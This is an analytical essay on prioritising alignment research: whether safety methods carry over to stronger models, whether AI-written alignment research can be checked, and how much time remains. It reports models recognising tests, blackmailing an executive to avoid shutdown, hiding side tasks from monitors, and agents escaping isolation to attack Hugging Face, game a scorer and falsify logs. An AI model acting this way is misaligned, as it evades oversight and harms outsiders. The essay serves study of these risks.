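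Some scores might be negative, which a scale starting at 0 can't record. Training agents not to take visibly forbidden actions might teach them to hide what they are doing, like the training on written reasoning that Jha and colleagues discuss. If a researcher therefore scores the agents project at −5 for superintelligence, its average falls from 4 to 2.5, and it drops from joint second to last.

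The example shows that people can agree on every score and still have good reason to choose different projects, because they differ about weights or stakes. It also shows that the best choice under uncertainty can be one that nobody with a single goal would make. It doesn't show that realistic tests are the best project, since that depends on the invented numbers. At equal weights, the tests stay ahead until their total of 21 points drops by five. A researcher who doubts that people can keep fooling more capable models might score them 1, 5, 3 and 5, which would lower their average to 3.5, below both agents and grading.

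## Whether work on present models carries over to stronger ones

Researchers who experiment on today's models disagree about how much they are also learning about stronger ones. If methods carry over, a single project can help both align superintelligence and make present deployments safe; otherwise, a researcher has to choose between these goals.

The invented scores for the five projects show how much can depend on this. The agents project scored 9 for present deployments but only 1 for superintelligence, while the tests project scored 6 and 4. Suppose instead that the same fraction t of each project's value for present systems carries over to superintelligence. With equal weights, the totals across the four goals are

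agents: 9t + 15

tests: 6t + 17

The agents project is the better choice when t is above two-thirds. Two researchers who agree about the goals and about present systems could therefore still choose different projects because they disagree about how much of the work carries over to stronger models.

### What might carry over

A measurement, such as how often a model lies, describes only that model. A tool fitted to one model's internal activity usually has to be refitted for the next one. But the procedure for making the tool may stay useful for longer, and so may the knowledge that a certain kind of training goes wrong.

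People who expect transfer point out that developers have made several generations of language models in much the same way, by training a large network on text and then rewarding it for good answers. If the next generations come from the same process, they will probably have similar faults. The gradual progress that Shah and colleagues expect would make this more likely. Developers also get practice with every release, so even when a method fails, they may have become better at noticing the failure and replacing the method.

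A method that works on present models may fail on a stronger one, which may have an ability the method's designers didn't allow for, such as recognising tests. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about failures that appear only when a system could win is another reason for doubt.

A method's past success doesn't settle whether it will work on stronger models. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after n in a row as (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a method that had worked on four generations of models would have a 5/6 chance of working on the fifth. But the rule treats every generation as a draw from the same process, and people who doubt that methods will carry over think a system capable of takeover would be a different kind of case.

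### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic noticed that models rarely do anything harmful after saying they are being tested, and that this model often said so. Ignoring those runs would have worked only if the model always mentioned its suspicions. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how Anthropic checked whether unspoken suspicion was also improving the results.

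The auditors compared the model's internal activity early and late in the last stage of training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into components, many of which people can interpret. On tests for misalignment, several components associated with fake or fictional material had become more active. The auditors selected ten components of roughly this kind. They got four more directions by taking pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real, and subtracting the activity on one from the activity on the other. Then they pushed the model's activity away from one direction at a time and repeated the tests.

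The main test set contained 100 invented situations that tempted the model to do wrong. In one, the model had been giving away a company's secrets and could delete the evidence before an inspection.

| Test set | How often the model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
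| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The figures of 0% and about 8% are therefore accurate, but they come from one test set, and 8–9% was the highest rate for any direction. Most directions gave 1–5% or nothing. The highest of many results is probably due partly to luck, and 100 prompts is a small sample. Even if the true rate were 3%, about one such sample in 20 would contain no misaligned actions.

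Suppressing ten random components just as strongly produced no misaligned actions, so arbitrary disturbance to the model probably doesn't explain the effect. But the auditors couldn't rule out that some of their directions also carried information about ethics, in which case suppressing them would have weakened something besides the model's awareness of tests.

Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions about 11% of the time on the temptation tests and over 40% of the time on research sabotage. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explained only part of the improvement. The comparison isn't quite even, because nobody suppressed Sonnet 4's awareness, and doing so might have raised its rates too.

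Sonnet 4.5 may not have been better than earlier models at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model remarked on being tested in 16.6% of scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as its predecessors. Anthropic thinks training made the recognition more prominent in the model's processing. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. When the auditors suppressed its awareness of being tested, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and rarely pursued aims of its own.

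This is somewhat encouraging for people who expect present work to carry over to stronger models. The tests had stopped working properly, but the auditors found out before release and partly repaired them. The autoencoder they had fitted to one snapshot of the model also worked on others, though these were all versions of the same model.

The audit also supports the other side, because tests that had been informative about one generation gave a misleading result of zero on the next. Anthropic suspects that its safety training contributed, since that training had begun to cover more behaviours like those in the tests. The 100 temptations closely resembled scenarios the company had used in training. The auditors were alerted partly because the model talked about being tested, which a stronger model might not do. The failures they uncovered were mostly obedience to bad instructions, so the audit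 provides little evidence about a system with goals of its own, which is what people who worry about superintelligence fear most.

### The same methods on later models

Anthropic has applied the suppression method to several later models, including Claude Opus 4.6, where it used automated audits, tests of deception and flattery, and questions about biology. In ordinary testing, Anthropic had found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as the previous Opus model's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions and changed little else. He adds that suppression made the model mention tests less often but, at least on some measures, didn't much reduce its unstated awareness of them.

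A summary by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness* reports similar results for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, and the rates stayed below those of two earlier models in their normal state. But in Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, deception reportedly rose more sharply under suppression than in any earlier generation.

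These results show that the procedure can be repeated on new models, but not that it keeps giving the right answer. Nobody knows the true rate of misalignment in any of these models, so a small increase could mean that a model is well aligned or that the suppression missed most of its awareness. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. If so, this habit would also protect people in real use, and the rate measured under suppression would overestimate misbehaviour there. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimated awareness in that later model. It adds that the AI systems judging the tests come largely from the same model family, so they may share the model's assumptions.

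Some tests have stopped being useful. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it introduced scenarios in which a model could, for example, blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. All the leading models it tried were surprisingly willing to do so. It later ran about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set on Sonnet 4.5, which acted deceptively only twice. For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results because the model so often recognised the scenarios as tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company as saying it did not trust the set to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind. A researcher who had spent a year refining those scenarios would have been left with little they could use, though the general finding that models might behave this way could still matter.

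A better-behaved model can also make a test useless. Anthropic used to check whether a model's written reasoning reflected its real motives by looking at cases of subtle misbehaviour. Recent models no longer misbehave in those ways often enough for the check to be informative.

This matters because people rely on that reasoning to monitor models. In trials, Anthropic told Sonnet 4.5 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitoring model. It succeeded about 1.5% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning and 43% when the monitor couldn't, compared with 31% for the best earlier model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may well be better aligned, but if the flags depended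 partly on reading its reasoning, some of the drop could come from missed cases.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) follows attacks across four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The researchers evolve a collection of prompts that get past one model's safeguards, then try the same prompts on the others. If old attacks still work on newer models, the improvements in safety may have been superficial. As the title indicates, safety did not rise steadily from one generation to the next. The statistics are weak, however, because each model had only three runs. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so even if one model beat the other in every run, a two-sided test would give

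p = 2/20 = 0.10

which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A better study would need more runs as well as more generations.

### What the Hugging Face breach adds

In July 2026, existing systems failed in several ways that researchers had discussed mainly as future dangers. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

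The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt by the agents to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

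In its technical report, OpenAI connects the breach to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend. The company studied this problem a decade ago and says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. But when it reviewed the training of the main model involved, it found that the model had cheated more often as training went on and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Tasks that may have been impossible made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 hacking tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

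This is good evidence that problems can carry over. Reward hacking was already a research problem ten years ago, and it still matters in far more capable systems. The evidence is less encouraging about solutions, because patching individual hacks left the general tendency in place. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the methods agents had been using to get around its controls, and by 8 July agents had found a new way to exchange messages through the same software.

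In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That is a strong result for people working on present deployments. But OpenAI designed the test for a failure it already knew about, so the test can't show whether the same safeguards would stop the next kind of failure.

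The breach is weaker evidence about takeover. People worried about takeover expect concealment, but the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. Still, the breach shows that people may not act on the warning signs of a failure. In May, an OpenAI team had seen agents passing messages. In June, an alert led to an investigation, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. Developers who plan to learn from mistakes with each generation of models also need to recognise those mistakes in time.

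### Results that would change minds

Researchers could test transfer fairly by fixing the method in advance. They could train a hidden fault into a model, publish a procedure for finding it, and then apply the same procedure to the next three or four generations of models, each with the same kind of fault. Because they planted the faults, they would know whether the procedure was right, which nobody knows for the suppression results.

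If the procedure kept working on models with much greater awareness of tests, people who doubt transfer would have reason to doubt it less. They could still object that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. If the procedure got gradually worse, developers would have at least some warning. A sudden failure after several successes should most worry people who expect transfer.

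Researchers could also test whether a model's misbehaviour depends on its chance of success. They could give the model the same temptation many times while varying its apparent chance of getting away with it, from perhaps 1% to 99%. If the model misbehaved only when its chances looked very good, its clean record in ordinary tests would mean much less, and people who expect transfer should lower their estimate. If it behaved the same at all odds, that would count somewhat in favour of transfer, though it might still behave differently if it could gain control over its developers. The experiment would work only if the model believed the odds were real, so the researchers would first need tests that it couldn't recognise as tests.

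## Whether AI systems can do alignment research that people can check

AI systems may soon be able to design and run experiments like these themselves. But someone whose end goal is automated alignment research also needs the work to be good, and needs people to be able to tell it from bad work.

Suppose a share p of the papers that AI systems write is sound, and human reviewers accept a share s of the sound papers and a share f of the flawed ones. The share of accepted papers that is sound is then

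ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If half of an AI system's papers are sound, and reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones, then 80% of accepted papers are sound. If a better system writes sound papers 80% of the time, but its mistakes are so convincing that reviewers accept 80% of its flawed papers as well as 80% of its sound ones, then the share of accepted papers that are sound is still 80%. People have no more reason to trust an accepted paper than before, even though the new system is a much better researcher.

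### Work with a score and work without one

Some research tasks have a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these tasks "crisp". It calls a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear test and experts may reasonably disagree about the answer, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people can see whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define "bus" precisely. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

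Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments forced them to abandon the idea. Experiments may not correct alignment researchers' mistakes in time, because the researchers may not get a second attempt.

Alignment research also involves a lot of fuzzy work. Researchers have to judge how much they can learn about the real danger from each proxy task, then combine many of these judgements into one estimate of the chance that the next system is scheming.

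The second step can go wrong even if every paper is correct. Suppose people initially give a new system a 50% chance of scheming. AI researchers write ten papers, each reporting a test that an aligned system would always pass and a scheming one would pass half the time. The system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that would let any system pass, the chance of scheming is about 9%. Even if every paper admitted this 10% risk, people who treated it as ten separate risks would greatly underestimate the chance of scheming.

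Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to catch, even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage anything. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. AI systems may also make errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model will tend to make the same errors, and reviewers with a huge number of papers to read will probably check each one less carefully.

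For now, many of the errors AI systems make are easy to catch. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, and anyone can catch such a claim by running the code.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

AI systems have done best at alignment work that can be scored. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a larger test from Anthropic's fellows programme. The agents in this test, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models.

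The agents worked on one failure at a time. Four of them surveyed the literature, then five others proposed training methods in parallel for up to 48 hours and read one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed just by doing very well on an easy one. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to train a model to copy a stronger one.

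According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held under Petri, an automated audit that generates new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

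For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored in the same way. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. Giving an agent a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

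Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents, unlike the human participants, could see their scores and try again. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with independent random errors, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard errors too high. Chen and colleagues also say that the participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that people at leading companies may have more time and resources to develop ideas.

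The figures for deception need particular care because Anthropic's summary compares two different kinds of average. The 85% of the gap closed by the agents is an average over the best methods from several runs, while the 20% closed by people is an average over the human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The methods may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

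In another experiment, a model helped align a stronger one, which is closer to what automated alignment research would require. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because Sonnet was trying to raise the early version's score on that audit, the result provides little evidence about failures the audit doesn't cover.

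Somebody has to think of a failure before an agent can improve a score that measures it. Anthropic's tests did not include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution until after its models had broken into outside systems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their results may not extend to research that is hard to check.

### Two research questions without a benchmark

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that had no score to improve. Each was the main question of one of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Opus 4.8 agents had six days to write their own paper on each question, with $3,000 worth of model use, GPUs and access to the web. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

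One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has changed in character. Only the first is close to alignment.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all their technical problems themselves, though nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, then abandoned them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

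The agents had AI reviewers, and the one built into their setup never accepted a draft. It found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but listed them among minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Perhaps AI systems can judge research better than they can do it, which would help people check it. This experiment can't show that, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

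Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found much the same failures. They plan to test more papers and newer models, which may do better.

The results are easy to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents got benchmark feedback after every attempt on whether they were getting closer. The agents in the NeurIPS test had to judge for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had tested it badly, and they did this poorly.

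The graders saw this easily because they had spent months on the same questions. So checking worked in both studies, with a benchmark in one and unusually well-prepared experts in the other. Neither study tested what Bowkis and colleagues fear most, wrong research that is good enough to convince an expert.

### What the developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own measurements in September 2026, and outsiders can't fully check either. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI classifier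 to judge success and counted only tasks with a clear outcome, so the figures leave out much of the work that is hardest to check.

Anthropic rates its AI research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share was less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous.

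Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, which may be better than asking staff how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an earlier Anthropic report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. But a record of who did the work doesn't show how good the work was.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck for ordinary programming at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Reviewers can at least run code, which they can't do with an argument about whether a system is trustworthy.

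### Whether capabilities research speeds up more

If AI systems are best at work that can be scored, they may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure it, and try again. Alignment researchers can do this for sycophancy but not for takeover. Partly because of this difference, Greenblatt estimates in the alignment roadmap that safety research speeds up less than AI research as a whole.

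Chen and colleagues, whose results are among the most encouraging for automated alignment, share the worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each idea took only half an hour of training to test. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers might need many runs of that length to see them reliably. OpenAI also says it can't assume that alignment will keep pace.

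A company could make up some of the difference by assigning more of its AI systems to safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was 12% for research done by AI itself. These figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. But more computing power would help much less if the shortage is of people who can judge the results.

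Supporters of automated research reply that before a handoff, AI systems need to do a large amount of fairly ordinary experimental work, such as finding training methods that make scheming less likely and building better monitors, but don't have to solve the hardest conceptual problems. People can check much of this work, and the systems that take over can do the remaining research. On this view, the main question is whether AI speeds up the ordinary work enough, even if it speeds up capabilities research more.

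One objection is that if ordinary experiments would do so much good, developers could pay far more people to run them now. Supporters have a good answer, which is that many of the experiments require stronger models than anyone has yet. They also say the work is hard to hand to a large workforce because it is hard to verify, but this helps their case less, since people would have to verify the work of AI systems too.

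However modest the experiments are, somebody still has to decide whether the evidence as a whole justifies a handoff, which is the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues think people get wrong. The reply therefore reduces the conceptual work needed beforehand, perhaps by a lot, but can't eliminate it.

### What to work on if the sceptics are right

Suppose AI systems will soon do measurable work well but still do conceptual work badly. A person who spends a year looking for a training method that improves an existing benchmark would be competing with agents that cost about $4 an hour to run. By comparison, Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Preparing for an early handoff would also be less useful, because the systems wouldn't be ready to take over the research.

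If AI systems can't do alignment research that people can check, deciding what to measure and building benchmarks for failures that don't have one would become more valuable. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving that work to people in either case. Theory would also become more valuable, as would studying how far results on proxy tasks carry over to stronger systems. Verifying a slowdown agreement would be worth more too, because people would need longer to do all this work themselves.

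In the invented scores for the five projects, theory averaged 3.25, agents 4 and tests 5.25. Suppose AI systems would never do the theory project but would, with probability a, soon do the agents project whatever the researcher chose. The researcher's own work on agents is then worth 4(1 − a) on average, which is less than 3.25 once a is above about 0.19. By the same calculation, the tests project is worth less than theory once the probability that AI systems would soon do it is above about 0.38.

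The value of the grading project depends on why someone is sceptical. If AI systems can't produce good conceptual work, graders will find little of it, though they could still stop bad work from getting through. If the systems can produce good work but people can't recognise it, grading becomes the bottleneck, and the grading project probably gains more value than any other. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several studies that a researcher could start now. One would give non-experts questions that only experts can answer and test which kinds of AI help bring their judgements closer to the experts'. In another, one team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would use AI to look for them.

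Someone who thinks the sceptics are wrong has less reason to choose theory, since AI systems might later do the same work in weeks. Theory that helps people check those systems would still be worth doing early.

### A result that would settle most of it

Researchers could measure both abilities in one experiment. They could collect perhaps 100 conceptual questions that experts have settled since a model's training data ended, and have the model write a paper on each without access to later work. Reviewers who didn't know the answers would decide which papers to accept. Some human papers would be mixed in so that reviewers couldn't just reject whatever looked like AI writing. Comparing the reviewers' decisions with the known answers would give p, s and f. The researchers would then repeat the experiment on the next few generations of models.

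The sample would need to be large, because even reviewers who caught all 50 flawed papers in a test could still accept as many as about 6% of flawed papers in general. Settled questions may also be easier to check than open ones, which could be why experts were able to settle them. An encouraging result would therefore be weaker evidence than a discouraging one.

If the share of sound papers rose over several generations of models and reviewers kept catching nearly all the flawed ones, sceptics would have much less reason to doubt automated alignment research. But if reviewers accepted more of the flawed papers with each generation, better models would be making more convincing mistakes, and supporters would have good reason to put grading ahead of everything else or change their goal.

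## How much time is left and whether more can be had

Repeating an experiment on several generations of models takes years, and dangerous systems may arrive before the results are in. Other slow projects face the same problem. A researcher therefore needs some idea of how much time is left and whether anyone can gain more.

### How a deadline changes the ranking

Suppose dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and an even chance of arriving within M years. A project that takes L years then finishes in time with probability

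0.5^(L/M)

In the invented scores for the five projects, theory got 9 for superintelligence and the tests got 4. Suppose theory takes ten years, the tests take one, and a project that finishes late is worthless. The table shows each score multiplied by the chance of finishing in time.

| Even chance of dangerous AI within | Theory | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 8 years | 3.8 | 3.7 |
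| 24 years | 6.7 | 3.9 |

Theory is the better choice only if M is above about 7.7 years. Even someone who cares only about superintelligence could therefore do better by choosing the tests.

A short delay helps theory only a little. If M is 3, delaying the danger by two years raises theory's chance of finishing in time from 10% to 16%. The delay would have to last about six and a half years for theory to become the better choice. The calculation may undervalue theory, since partial results may be useful and AI systems may be able to finish the work sooner.

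### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts of advanced AI range from next year to the middle of the century or later, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that their median date for general AI was 2050. The median for superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, was 2047.

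Those dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of general AI by then is only about 40%. The definition is also demanding, since the AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Some people think other dangerous abilities could arrive much sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

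Amodei's warning could be right even if AI doesn't outperform most professionals at every desk job until 2050, because a swarm could hijack computers long before then. Superintelligent AI researchers next year would be harder to reconcile with that date, because such systems could probably learn the remaining jobs within a few years.

None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. The panel answered before the summer, when Amodei thinks progress became drastically faster. He has seen unreleased models that most forecasters haven't, but he also has a company to promote. Mowshowitz was giving his own impression.

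A researcher needs a forecast of the event that would make their project too late. People need good ways to grade AI-written alignment research before they start relying on it, and they could start well before 2050 even if the panel is right. Theory has to be ready before anyone builds a system that people can't correct. Methods for verifying compliance with an agreement have to be ready when governments are willing to sign one, which depends more on politics than on AI capabilities.

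### Work that companies will do anyway

The pace of progress also affects how much work other people will do. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made this argument in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk*. "Takeoff" means the transition to AI far more capable than people.

Shlegeris argued that if takeoff is sudden, the danger won't become much more obvious beforehand than it was when he was writing, so the few people who are already worried will have to do most of the alignment research. If takeoff is gradual, weaker systems will show many of the same problems first, and companies will work on them because they want products that behave well. Worried researchers should then try to predict what the companies will neglect and work on that.

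So far, events look more like his gradual case. After the 2026 break-ins, companies put far more effort into controlling their agents. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety-related teams and is moving more than 100 other employees. One more person working on unauthorised actions by agents probably adds less now than a year earlier.

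However, progress can be gradual in Shlegeris's sense and still be fast. Companies may see a problem and assign people to it, but run out of time to solve it. Researchers could also leave a problem to companies that never work on it. His argument is therefore strongest for work that companies have already started, and for work they have little reason to do, such as letting outsiders check their claims.

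### Greenblatt's five plans

How much time people get depends partly on how much governments and companies will give up for safety. In October 2025, Greenblatt sorted possible situations into five plans according to their level of this political will. The last column of the table is illustrative and isn't his.

| Plan | Who acts, and how much time they have | What they do | Work that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
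| A | Countries cooperate closely, for about ten years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly | Theory and verification |
| B | The US government secures one to three years | Concentrate on safety | Methods that take a year or two to develop |
| C | A leading company uses its lead of two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then make a quick and possibly "janky" handoff | Grading AI-written research |
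| D | A small team inside a company has limited computing power | Get safety research out of AI systems and prepare for a plausibly safe handoff | Methods that are cheap to run |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Try to increase political will | Demonstrations of danger |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Given the risk and likelihood of each situation, he would direct most effort to Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies make the important decisions.

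The middle plans, C and D, are attractive because they leave more takeover risk to remove than Plan A does, and somebody wants to remove it. A method that removed a tenth of the risk would lower it by 0.7 percentage points under Plan A. Under Plan E, the method could lower the risk by 7.5 points, but almost nobody would be trying to use it.

A researcher could instead try to change which situation people end up in. Raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point at the expense of Plan E would reduce overall takeover risk by 0.68 points. If there is a 60% chance of ending up in Plan C or D, a technical project for those situations would have to cut the risk there by about 1.1 points to reduce overall risk as much. Someone who thinks governments are close to acting may find it easier to raise the chance of Plan A, and so favour work on verification or demonstrations. Someone who thinks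 politics is stuck should prefer methods that a small team could use.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher also plan for several futures but reach a different conclusion. According to *we need breadth first ai safety plans*, they compare four scenarios and prefer "Off Switch and Halt" because it depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. But a plan with fewer conditions isn't always more likely to work. A plan with three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, has a 12.5% chance of working, which is better than a plan with a single condition that has a 5% chance. Greenblatt and anyone who favours a halt therefore need to compare their estimates of how likely governments are to agree to one.

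### How much time the companies have gained

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

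Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants a law that requires every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days at first.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

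| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait required by law | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively |
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Postponing the training run gains only about 6% of the six weeks, because the rest of the company's research continues. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing but expects it to make up for only part of the delay. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of the postponement. The estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain. The estimate for the 60–90 day wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

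Even that two-month wait would provide only a twelfth to a sixth of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. He considers time more valuable now than in 2023, when slowing down to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Outsiders also can't check how long Anthropic waited. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to continue, and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved the date, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

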